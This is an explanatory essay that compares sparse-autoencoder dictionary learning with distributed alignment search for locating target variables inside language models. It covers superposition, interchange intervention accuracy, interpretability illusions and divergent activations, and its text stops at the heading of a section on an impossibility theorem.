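# Can Unsupervised Dictionary Learning Match Supervised Subspace Search?

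## Two ways to find a variable inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. Much of the research involves finding where a network represents a particular variable. For example, some of the numbers a language model computes may represent the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, or whether the ones column carries when the model adds 17 and 25. The variable a researcher wants to find is called the target variable.

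The two main ways to find a variable inside a language model are unsupervised dictionary learning and supervised subspace search. Unsupervised dictionary learning, usually done with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), breaks the model's internal numbers down into a long list of directions without using any information about the target variable. The researcher then searches the list for the variable. Supervised subspace search, usually done with distributed alignment search (DAS), starts with the target variable and trains a small set of directions to carry it.

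The supervised method, DAS, is currently ahead. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, found DAS the best at locating known variables, and in the same year Google DeepMind made SAE research a lower priority. It is less clear whether DAS leads because of a fundamental advantage or because of how people currently train dictionaries. The case for each explanation depends on what the two methods take as input and what their training optimises.

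### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small models including Pythia-70M. In that model, an activation in the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) has 512 numbers, so it corresponds to an arrow in a space with 512 axes. A subspace is a set of vectors in that space that is closed under addition and scaling. A plane through the origin is a two-dimensional subspace, and a single direction spans a one-dimensional subspace.

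The simplest hope would be that each axis, or neuron, stands for one concept. Some neurons do look like that, but many respond to several unrelated things, and in large language models a clean neuron seems to be the exception. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore work with a looser idea, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept has its own direction, which need not line up with any axis, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly it is present:

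x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation, the w's are directions and the f's are the strengths. In a well-known example from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Another reason to expect directions is that most of the computation in a neural network is linear. A later layer can therefore pick out a concept stored along a direction in a single step, but would need several steps to decode a more complicated representation.

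The hypothesis is a working assumption with exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses days of the week and months of the year, which appear to lie on circles inside two-dimensional subspaces. A single direction would capture only part of such a circle. Some researchers suspect that the circles arise from several correlated one-dimensional concepts squeezed together, but this is unsettled.

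A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more than 512 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. The number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. But the overlap causes interference, because reading a concept along its direction also picks up a fraction of every other active concept whose direction overlaps with it. If concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping concepts are rarely active together, and the benefit of storing more concepts outweighs the interference.

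Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in tiny networks that had to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were often active together, the network kept the two most important, gave them perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Both their paper and the survey include caveats about extending these results to real language models. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron responding to two concepts is weak evidence of superposition, since two perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes produce the same effect.

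Their smallest example of superposition stores two concepts in one number, the first minus the second. Each concept independently has value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A simple nonlinear rule reads a positive number as the first concept, a negative number as the second, and zero as neither, so it is wrong only when both are present. At p = 0.05 this rule recovers about 95% of the variance of each concept, and it approaches 100% as p falls. The best linear rule recovers half, whatever p is. A method for undoing superposition therefore needs some nonlinearity, and it needs to return more directions than the space has dimensions. Principal component analysis, the standard statistical tool for finding important directions, is linear and returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

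### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small neural network that learns a dictionary, a list of directions whose weighted sums reconstruct the activations. Each direction in the list is an atom. The number saying how strongly an atom is active on a given input is a latent. In the baseline form of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder computes the latents z from an activation x, and a decoder computes a reconstruction x̂ from the latents:

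z = ReLU(E(x − c) + a)

x̂ = Dz + c

For an activation of d numbers and a dictionary of n atoms, E is a matrix with n rows and d columns, and D has d rows and n columns. The offsets a and c are learned. ReLU supplies the nonlinearity by replacing negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the atoms, so the second line adds up the atoms, each multiplied by its latent. The designer chooses n to be larger than d. Cunningham and colleagues used dictionaries with as few as 2d atoms, while Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, trained on GPT-4 activations, has 16 million latents.

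Training adjusts E, D, a and c to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. It favours dictionaries that preserve whatever makes activations differ from one another, and it weights discrepancies by their size. The second term is a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute values of the latents, multiplied by a constant λ that sets its weight relative to the first term. It favours reconstructing each activation with few, small latents. With only the first term, an SAE with more atoms than dimensions could reconstruct every activation perfectly in countless uninformative ways, and with only the second it would set every latent to zero. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every atom, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking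 the latents and lengthening the atoms to compensate.

The penalty also pulls all the latents below their proper size during training, because it is smaller when the latents are smaller, even if the same atoms are active. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, in which the encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error. Some latents also stop being active on any input during training. These made up as much as 90% of the dictionary in some runs without countermeasures, and 7% of the 16-million-latent dictionary trained with them.

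This training needs only a large set of activations, which come from running the model on ordinary text. It is called "unsupervised" because it uses no labels and its loss does not include carries, answer positions or any other target variable. A dictionary still counts as unsupervised if its training also uses the model's own weights and outputs, as some newer designs do.

An SAE can learn latents that are surprisingly easy to interpret, even without labels. Cunningham and colleagues found one that is active on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the activation mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the model uses the latent to write possessives and contractions like "let's". But other latents respond to the apostrophes in words like "don't" and "we'll", so it is not obvious whether a researcher who wanted "apostrophe" as a target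 variable should call this a success.

The latents in a trained dictionary are also unnamed, so someone has to choose which ones represent the target variable. This choice may use labels. Mueller and colleagues learn a mask over the latents, using the same supervision that DAS receives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, match latents to the topic tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites. Neither method changes the atoms, which were learned without supervision.

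### Detecting a variable with a linear probe

If labels are available, the most direct way to use them is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from an activation. To look for the carry, a researcher would run the model on many sums, record the activation at some layer and token position, and label each one by whether the ones column carries. They would then fit a direction w and a threshold so that w·x is above the threshold only for sums that carry. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. This is a good comparison because each row of the encoder also computes a weighted sum of the activation and compares it with a threshold.

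A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues note that even networks with random, untrained weights make broad families of properties linearly readable, so a probe can succeed on a property that plays no part in the trained computation. They also cite Gurnee and colleagues, who found single neurons that detect French text in models of several sizes, though the models relied on these neurons to different degrees. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss (prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

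A probe can also fail when the information is present. In the example of two concepts sharing one number, a linear probe explains only half the variance, however well a nonlinear probe could recover both concepts.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers can test whether a model uses a variable by changing the variable and watching the output. Setting an activation to zero or to random noise may put the model into a state it never reaches on real text. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, instead takes the new value from another input. The researcher runs the model on a *source* input and stores part of an activation, then runs it on a *base* input, overwrites the same part with the stored values, and lets the computation continue.

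One example, from Mueller and colleagues, is the carry in addition. In the base, 17 + 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the source, 30 + 47, the ones digits sum to 7, so the carry is 0. Suppose some part of the activation holds the carry and nothing else. Copying that part from the source into the base should make the model compute 17 + 25 with a carry of 0. The ones digit is still 2, but the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the model should output 32.

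The model would output the predicted 32 only if the swap moved the carry alone. If the swap moved the entire source sum, the output would be 77, and if it moved nothing relevant, the output would remain 42.

The prediction also depends on a hypothesis about how the model adds. Researchers write this hypothesis as a causal model, essentially a short program with named intermediate variables. For addition, the program splits each number into tens and ones and sets the carry to 1 if the ones digits sum to ten or more. It then adds the tens digits and the carry to get the leading digits of the answer, and uses the last digit of the ones sum as the final digit. Because the program is fully known, researchers can make the same swap on its carry variable to see what the language model should output if the hypothesis is right.

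Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two agree:

IIA = (base–source pairs on which the model's output after the swap equals the causal model's output after the swap) ÷ (all pairs)

An IIA of 1 means that, over all pairs tested, the chosen part of the activation does exactly what the hypothesised variable does. With randomly drawn sums, swapping the carry should change the answer about half the time. A test needs both pairs where the answer should change and pairs where it shouldn't, because otherwise a swap that always changed the answer, or never did, could get a misleadingly high score. Mueller and colleagues also discard pairs on which the model gets the original sums wrong, since a model's mistakes are of little use in explaining a correct algorithm.

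A low score may mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place or that the variable does not exist. Every method Mueller and colleagues tried scored poorly on addition, and they suspect that the language models they tested may contain no carry variable.

### Distributed alignment search

To run an interchange intervention, researchers must choose which part of the activation to swap. Early work swapped groups of neurons, which fails if the variable lies along a direction that isn't aligned with individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed DAS to remove that restriction. DAS swaps the contents of a subspace, and it finds the subspace by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation used to train neural networks.

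Let b be the base activation and s the source activation, each with d numbers. Let R be a matrix with k rows and d columns whose rows are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and all are perpendicular to one another. The rows span a k-dimensional subspace. The swap replaces b with

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Rb gives the k coordinates of the base activation within the subspace, and Rs gives those of the source. Multiplying the difference, Rs − Rb, by Rᵀ turns these k numbers back into a vector of length d. Adding that vector to b gives an activation that matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

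Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs True only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is True when their activations add up to more than 1.8. The base input is (0, 1), with hidden activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input is (1, 1), with hidden activation (0.60, 1.28). Giving the base the source's first input should flip the answer from False to True. But copying the first neuron's activation from the source to the base produces (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer stays False. One might conclude that the network has no separate record of its first input.

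Now let R be the single row (0.94, 0.34). Then Rb = 0 and Rs = 1, so the swap adds the whole row to b and produces (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88 and the answer is True. The first input therefore has a clean representation, along a direction that combines both neurons.

Here the right R follows from the network's weights. In a language model, finding R takes a supervised search. Each training example consists of a base input, a source input and the answer that the causal model gives after the swap. For the carry, one example is "17 + 25", "30 + 47" and "32". Training runs the language model on the base input with the swap in place, compares its output with the causal model's answer, and adjusts R to shrink the difference. The language model's weights stay frozen.

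Before running DAS, the researcher therefore needs a hypothesised algorithm that names the target variable, enough input pairs to test it, and a layer and token position to search. The researcher must also choose the number of dimensions, k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied DAS to the language model Alpaca, replaced the manual search for k with a learned mask. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this general strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first states the algorithm, then looks for it in the network.

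DAS can score very well when the hypothesis is right, but it does not succeed with every hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on a task with four objects, where the correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does. They hypothesised that the network first works out whether each pair matches. DAS found subspaces for these two variables with an IIA of 1.00 on the training pairs, while the best assignment of the variables to groups of neurons that they tried reached 0.73. When they hypothesised instead that the network keeps track of which object came first, DAS reached roughly 0.5, about what guessing would give.

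Their second experiment tested the language model BERT on a task that depended on whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS found a subspace for this relation with an IIA of 1.00, but the subspace split almost perfectly into two smaller ones, each holding the identity of one word. The model's later layers could evidently work out the relation from the two words, so DAS could get a perfect score even if its subspace did not contain the relation itself.

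A linear probe and a DAS subspace with k = 1 are both single directions fitted with the help of labels, but their training objectives differ. A probe is trained only to predict the label from the activation, without running the rest of the language model. DAS training changes the activation along the direction and runs all the later layers to check the effect on the model's answer. If a direction tracks the carry perfectly but has no influence downstream, changing it leaves the answer at 42, which counts as a failure. This test is stricter but harder to set up, because a probe needs one label per input, while DAS needs pairs of inputs and a theory of what the model does with the variable.

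Some argue that supervised search leads as a matter of principle, because the dictionary's training loss does not include the target variable and so does not push the dictionary to give it a direction, however large the dictionary grows. Others attribute the lead to current techniques. They argue that if a model really does build its activations out of sparse concepts, the activations already contain the evidence for those concepts' directions, and a better-trained dictionary will find them, including the one for the target variable.

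## What would count as matching, and whether the supervised subspace is a sound standard

A researcher who says that a dictionary matches DAS could mean several things. The weakest claim is that the dictionary contains a small set of latents that carries the target variable, and that swapping those latents between inputs works about as well as swapping the DAS subspace. A more useful claim is that someone with labels can find this set. A still more useful claim is that someone can find it without labels, for example by reading the texts on which each latent is active. Each claim can be about a single variable or about every variable the model uses.

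A good set of latents can exist even if nobody can find it. A dictionary with 16,384 atoms contains about 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of ten, too many to try, so any practical selection method may miss the best one. Mueller and colleagues tested whether labels are enough to find the set. They trained a mask over the latents with the same objective as DAS, but the mask was limited to atoms already learned, while DAS could adjust its directions. A low score for the mask could mean that no good set exists or that training missed it, and even a high score would not show that anyone could have found the set without labels.

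A single variable that the model clearly uses and the dictionary lacks would refute the claim about every variable, but confirming the claim would take a complete list of the model's variables, which nobody has. The benchmark covers eight variables and tests SAEs on six of them.

### Why swapping every latent is not enough

Matching DAS is trivial if the set of latents can be any size. If an SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, swapping all of its latents replaces the whole base activation with the whole source activation, whatever the atoms are. Mueller and colleagues included swapping the whole activation as a baseline. When the target variable was the answer to a multiple-choice question, this baseline scored 100% in the best layer of every model they tried, equalling or beating DAS. This is unsurprising, because late in the model the activation at the last token more or less is the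 answer.

A useful test must also check that other variables stay the same. In one of the benchmark's questions, a box is brown and the options for its colour are A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown), so the answer is D. Suppose this is the base, and the source is a similar question with options M, N, P and Q, where the answer is N, the second option. If the target variable is the *position* of the answer, the swap should change the position to "second" but keep the base's letters, so the model should output B. Swapping everything gives N. In the best layer, swapping everything scored 69% on answer position in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, while DAS scored 96% and 93%.

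RAVEL, another task in the benchmark, applies the same principle to facts about cities. Moving Tokyo's continent into a prompt about Paris should make the model complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Asia", but the model should still say that people in Paris speak French. Half of the base prompts test the swapped attribute, and half test a different one, so a method that moves everything about the city gets many of the second half wrong. For the continent variable in Gemma-2, the whole swap averaged 48% across layers, and DAS averaged 75%.

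Limiting the number of latents would not replace this check, because even a small set may fail to isolate the continent. A dictionary might have one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris, and swapping just those two could change the country and language along with the continent.

### Why DAS should never lose, and how it can

There is a simple argument that no dictionary can beat DAS. Fix a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k. For any k-dimensional subspace U, let A(U) be the IIA on the training pairs when researchers swap the contents of U. An ideal version of DAS returns U\*, the subspace with the highest A. Now take any k atoms from a dictionary, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. They span a k-dimensional subspace V. Since V is among the subspaces that the ideal search considered,

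A(U\*) ≥ A(V)

The argument applies however the dictionary was trained, and applies equally to k random directions, so it isn't evidence against dictionaries in particular. It also doesn't establish the size of the gap, which could be zero. We should expect a small gap even with a good dictionary, because only DAS optimises the score.

Both sides of the comparison need subspaces of the same dimension k, because a larger subspace can score higher or lower than a smaller one. In Gemma-2, on a set of school science questions, swapping the whole activation scored 100% on the answer variable in the best layer, while DAS scored 94%. This is consistent with the inequality, because DAS presumably searched subspaces with fewer dimensions than the whole activation. When the variable is a city's continent, swapping the whole activation scores lower than swapping a smaller subspace.

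Even with equal k, a real DAS run can fall short of the ideal. Gradient descent may stop at a subspace that is good but not the best. It also can't maximise IIA directly, because IIA counts right answers and does not change smoothly as the subspace rotates. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* explains, DAS instead minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the causal model's answer after the swap. The two objectives can favour different subspaces. Suppose there are two possible answers, and swapping one subspace gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on every pair. Its IIA is 100% and its loss is 0.67. Swapping another gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine pairs out of ten and 0.40 on the tenth. Its IIA is only 90%, but its loss is 0.10, so training favours it.

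In principle, a researcher could easily repair this kind of failure by starting DAS from the subspace that the dictionary's atoms span and keeping whichever subspace scores best during training. DAS would then do at least as well as the dictionary on the training pairs. If a dictionary beats DAS only because DAS was poorly optimised, the dictionary's atoms are still a useful starting point, but the supervised method has not reached its limit.

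The inequality also applies only to the training pairs. Choosing a direction in a 768-dimensional space means setting 767 independent numbers, and with few examples some of them will fit noise. Choosing one atom from a finished dictionary leaves much less room for overfitting. This matters for a task like the benchmark's simple multiple-choice questions, which has only about 100 examples. A dictionary could therefore do worse than supervised search on the training pairs but better on new ones, particularly if it was trained on far more text than the labelled set contains.

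Finally, swapping SAE latents is not the same operation as swapping a subspace. One way to swap a chosen set of latents is to replace the base activation b with

b + Σᵢ (zᵢ(s) − zᵢ(b)) Dᵢ

where the sum runs over the chosen latents, zᵢ(s) and zᵢ(b) are the values of latent i on the source and the base, and Dᵢ is its atom. The edit stays within the span of the atoms, but its size depends on the encoder, which sets weak readings to zero. In DAS, the edit is always a linear function of s − b. The SAE edit therefore lies outside the class of edits that DAS searches, and the inequality does not apply to it.

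This matters in the earlier example of two concepts stored in one number, where the activation x is the first concept minus the second. Suppose an SAE has the latents ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with atoms +1 and −1. In the base input, only the second concept is present, so x = −1. In the source input, neither is present, so x = 0. Swapping the first concept should change nothing, since it is absent from both inputs. Its latent is 0 in both, so the SAE swap correctly leaves x at −1. But a subspace method can only swap the whole line, because that is the only one-dimensional subspace, and this sets x to 0, which erases the second concept.

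A dictionary can therefore beat DAS in principle. In the benchmark, SAE latents scored higher than DAS on at least one variable, the carry in Gemma-2, though all scores on that variable were near chance. One could restore the inequality by letting the supervised search use nonlinear edits too, but a nonlinear search can find almost anything.

### Alignment maps that fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replace the rotation in DAS with an alignment map, which is any invertible function from a layer's activations to a list of numbers of the same length. The researcher applies the map to the base and source activations, replaces the base's numbers for the target variable with the source's, and applies the inverse map to the result. Sutter and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on the map's complexity, any network can be perfectly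 aligned with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs produce different activations and that the layer's activations can lead to every possible output.

Intuitively, when every input produces a distinct activation, the activation identifies the input. A complicated enough map can then compute the value of any variable in any algorithm, even if the network never does so itself. After the swap, the map can output an activation that makes the later layers produce the required answer. The researcher can therefore appear to find an algorithm in the network when the map is implementing it.

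Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this using language models with random weights. The task was indirect object identification, in which a sentence names two people, repeats one of the names, and should end with the other. For example, a model should complete "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom handed a fork to" with "Anna". Their nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100%, although these models cannot do the task. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task either. On the task with two pairs of objects that Geiger and colleagues used to introduce DAS, nonlinear maps scored over 80% on random networks. In trained networks, the linear method revealed differences between layers that disappeared with nonlinear maps.

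A dictionary scoring below an unrestricted nonlinear search means almost nothing, because the search would have succeeded on an untrained network too. A deficit against ordinary DAS is more informative, because DAS uses a linear rotation, and Sutter and colleagues note that the problem does not arise when the maps must be linear. SAE swaps are nonlinear, but an SAE learns its encoder before anyone has named the target variable, so only the selection step can adapt to the hypothesis. The method is therefore much less able to supply an algorithm that the network lacks.

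Because DAS searches only for linear subspaces, it can miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly. Mueller and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the poor results on addition. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow in exchange for accuracy. But they report that the map needed for a perfect score becomes simpler as a language model trains, so the map's complexity may be a better measure of what the model has learned than the score is.

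### The subspace illusion

Even a linear search can find a direction that the model does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap along such a direction can change the model's answer exactly as the hypothesis predicts. They call this an interpretability illusion. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

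h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third unit carries the input's effect to the output. The first is disconnected, so it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. We can swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). They differ along this direction only because the first unit differs, but the swap adds 2 to each of the first two units, so the new activation is (3, 2, 1). The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

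The swap makes the network behave as if its input were 5 without changing the unit that carries the input. It uses the variation in a disconnected unit to activate a dormant one. IIA would be 100%, and DAS could return this direction as easily as it could return the third unit.

This can happen in real language models because their MLP layers have many disconnected dimensions, where changes do not affect the layer's output. An MLP layer expands the activation into a longer vector, applies a nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by a matrix that shrinks it again before adding it to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the longer vector has 3,072 numbers and the output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the longer vector are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in most MLP layers between two components that pass a variable through the residual stream.

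They looked for one in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. The target variable was whether the repeated name ("Tom" in the example) comes first or second. DAS found one direction in the MLP activations of layer 8, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task, and another in the residual stream just after it. For each direction, they also removed the disconnected part and swapped only what remained, and then swapped the whole activation. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so there they removed the part that doesn't affect three attention heads, which use the position to copy the right name.

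They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference, in log-odds, for the right name over the other. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone on average, and more than 100% means it has reversed.

| Location | What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, layer 8 | DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
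| MLP, layer 8 | Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | DAS direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream | Whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The paper contains both a failure and a clear success for DAS. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and swapping the entire layer had no useful effect. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in all three versions. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the three heads' attention is most sensitive to, compared with around 0.03 for two random directions.

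A control with random weights supports the sceptical reading of the MLP direction. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices and left the rest of the model unchanged, they could still find a direction there, and its effect was even stronger. Such a direction can't reflect anything the layer learned.

### Is the illusion really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept the mathematics but argue that these directions are facts about how networks work. They also argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction, which has no effect on the output, is a bad test, because even the third unit of the toy network, with direction (0, 0, 1), fails it. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and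 a source of 5, the swap formula then gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect is gone.

The calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. A swap along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the output to 5. But the illusory direction then also gives 5, because the network has only one output and removing the disconnected part leaves both directions on the same line. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test can be used to distinguish a real direction from an illusory one.

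Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are somewhat artificial. Rotating the hidden units gives an equally valid description of the same network, in which the illusory direction carries the signal. They reply that a similar rotation in a language model would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream, and that there is good evidence that these components have different functions.

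The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main ones, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything, so they see no illusion. They also point out that a 50% reduction in preference can be negligible, since it could mean that the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference, about 33 to 1 on average. Roughly halving the log-odds reduces that to around 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues think this is significant because three components with effects of this size could together flip the answer.

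Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make a larger version of GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the experiment checks only whether the model returns the source's answer, and many directions could pass. The experiment on names doesn't have this problem, because its test sentences had new names, objects and templates.

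DAS results also agree with evidence from other methods. Earlier work on the same task had identified two attention heads in layer 8 as important for name position. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on all the heads in that layer except one, leaving out either of these two reduced IIA the most. No single head was enough, so the variable seems to be spread over many heads.

How much this explains a dictionary's lower score depends on where the comparison takes place. An SAE is trained on natural activations, and its training doesn't encourage it to learn an atom for a direction along which they never vary. If DAS outscores it inside an MLP layer by activating a dormant direction, the SAE may score lower because it describes the layer more accurately. This explanation is weaker in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS. Mueller and colleagues ran all of their comparisons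 between DAS and SAEs there, so the illusion probably doesn't explain most of the gap they found.

### Activations that never occur naturally

In the toy network, the illusory swap sets the second unit to 2, although it is 0 on every real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes the more general problem that interventions often create activations unlike any the model produces by itself. The model's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works.

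The paper proves that such divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Relative to the disc's centre, one input's activation is at (r, 0) and another's is at (0, r). Copying the first coordinate from the first activation to the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same happens for almost any shape. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates, because every combination of coordinates in it occurs naturally.

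The problem affects dictionaries as well as DAS. The researchers altered activations with three methods: DAS with a learned number of dimensions, SAE reconstructions, and shifts along the average difference between two groups of activations. With all three, the altered activations were farther from natural activations than samples of natural activations were from each other.

Divergence can be harmless. For example, adding a vector v to an activation doesn't change its product with a later layer's matrix W if Wv = 0. An edit may also exaggerate a variable without affecting the outcome if later layers use only a coordinate's sign. Divergence is harmful when it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use, because the resulting behaviour may appear to confirm a false hypothesis. It can also change behaviour in ways the test doesn't measure. The same edit can be harmless for a claim about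 the model's answer and misleading for a claim about an individual layer.

As a partial remedy, the paper adds a term to the DAS loss that keeps the swapped activations closer to natural ones. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, this term reduced divergence without lowering accuracy, so at least in that case, DAS's accuracy did not depend on all of the divergence. In small synthetic tasks, a version of the term that applies only to the dimensions carrying the variable improved results on unfamiliar inputs.

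When a dictionary scores below DAS, IIA should come with a measure of divergence from natural activations. If DAS keeps its lead when both methods stay equally close to natural activations, that is good evidence that the dictionary is missing something. If the lead disappears, it may have come from pathways that the model does not normally use. DAS seems more likely to use such pathways because its training rewards any direction that produces the right answer, while a mask over SAE latents can only choose among atoms that already help to reconstruct natural activations. But this does not show that SAE swaps are safer, so the divergence of both methods should be measured.

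### What DAS cannot suggest

IIA also does not measure one possible advantage of dictionaries over DAS, which is that they do not need a hypothesis. If DAS fails, as it did for the carry, the result does not show what the model does instead. A dictionary trained on the same activations gives the researcher latents to inspect, and one of them might be active on, say, sums in a particular range. The researcher could then write a new causal model around that quantity and test it with DAS.

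This matters more if several algorithms can fit the same network, as Sutter and colleagues note, citing work by Méloux and colleagues. A dictionary might then lack the variable in the researcher's hypothesis but contain the variables of another algorithm that describes the network just as well. That dictionary would fail to match DAS on the variable under test, but it could still lead the researcher to a better question.

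## The argument that a loss without labels cannot know its target

Some researchers argue that an unsupervised dictionary can miss a target variable however well people train it. The argument has three steps:

1. An SAE's loss depends only on the distribution of activations, meaning which activations occur and how often.
2. Two networks can have the same distribution of activations at some layer while their later layers use different directions.
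3. Training therefore gives both networks the same dictionary, and if the two sets of directions differ, that dictionary must be misaligned with at least one of them.

The first step follows from the loss, since the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty are both computed from activations alone. The random starting weights also affect the dictionary, but they contain no information about the later layers either. For the second step, researchers can keep a network's early layers and replace its later ones. The activations in between stay the same, but the directions that matter to the output can change.

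### Two networks, one dictionary

Suppose a layer's activations have just two numbers, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian (bell curve) distribution. Plotted on a plane, the activations form a round cloud. Network A outputs "yes" when x₁ is positive, so it depends only on position along the first axis, while network B uses the diagonal instead, outputting "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is positive.

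Suppose training returns the two axes as atoms. (An SAE with nonnegative latents would need a pair of opposite atoms for each axis, but this doesn't affect the argument.) These atoms are ideal for network A. In network B, the target variable is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the coordinate along the diagonal. Swapping the first atom's contents from a source s into a base b gives a readout of (s₁ + b₂)/√2 instead of (s₁ + s₂)/√2. The two expressions share one of their two terms, so their correlation is 0.5.

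Two standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. With ρ = 0.5 this is 2/3, so network B gives the desired answer in two thirds of cases, compared with one half by chance.

For example, network B answers "no" on the base (0.2, −1.5) and "yes" on the source (1, 0.5). Swapping the first atom produces (1, −1.5), and the answer is still "no". Swapping along the diagonal, as DAS would, produces (1.6, −0.1). These coordinates add up to 1.5, as in the source, and differ by 1.7, as in the base, so the swap has left the perpendicular variable unchanged.

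| What the swap replaces in network B | Correlation with the desired readout | Desired answer | Perpendicular variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1/2 of cases | Unchanged |
| First atom | 0.5 | 2/3 of cases | Partly replaced |
| Both atoms | 1 | All cases | Fully replaced |
| Diagonal direction | 1 | All cases | Unchanged |

Swapping both atoms always gives the desired answer, but only because it replaces the whole activation.

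A round cloud has no feature that favours the axes over other directions. Rotating every atom and the encoder together leaves the average loss unchanged, so the random starting weights would determine the dictionary's orientation. If an atom lies at an angle θ to the direction that a network reads, swapping along the atom gives a correlation of cos²θ.

### The impossibility theorem

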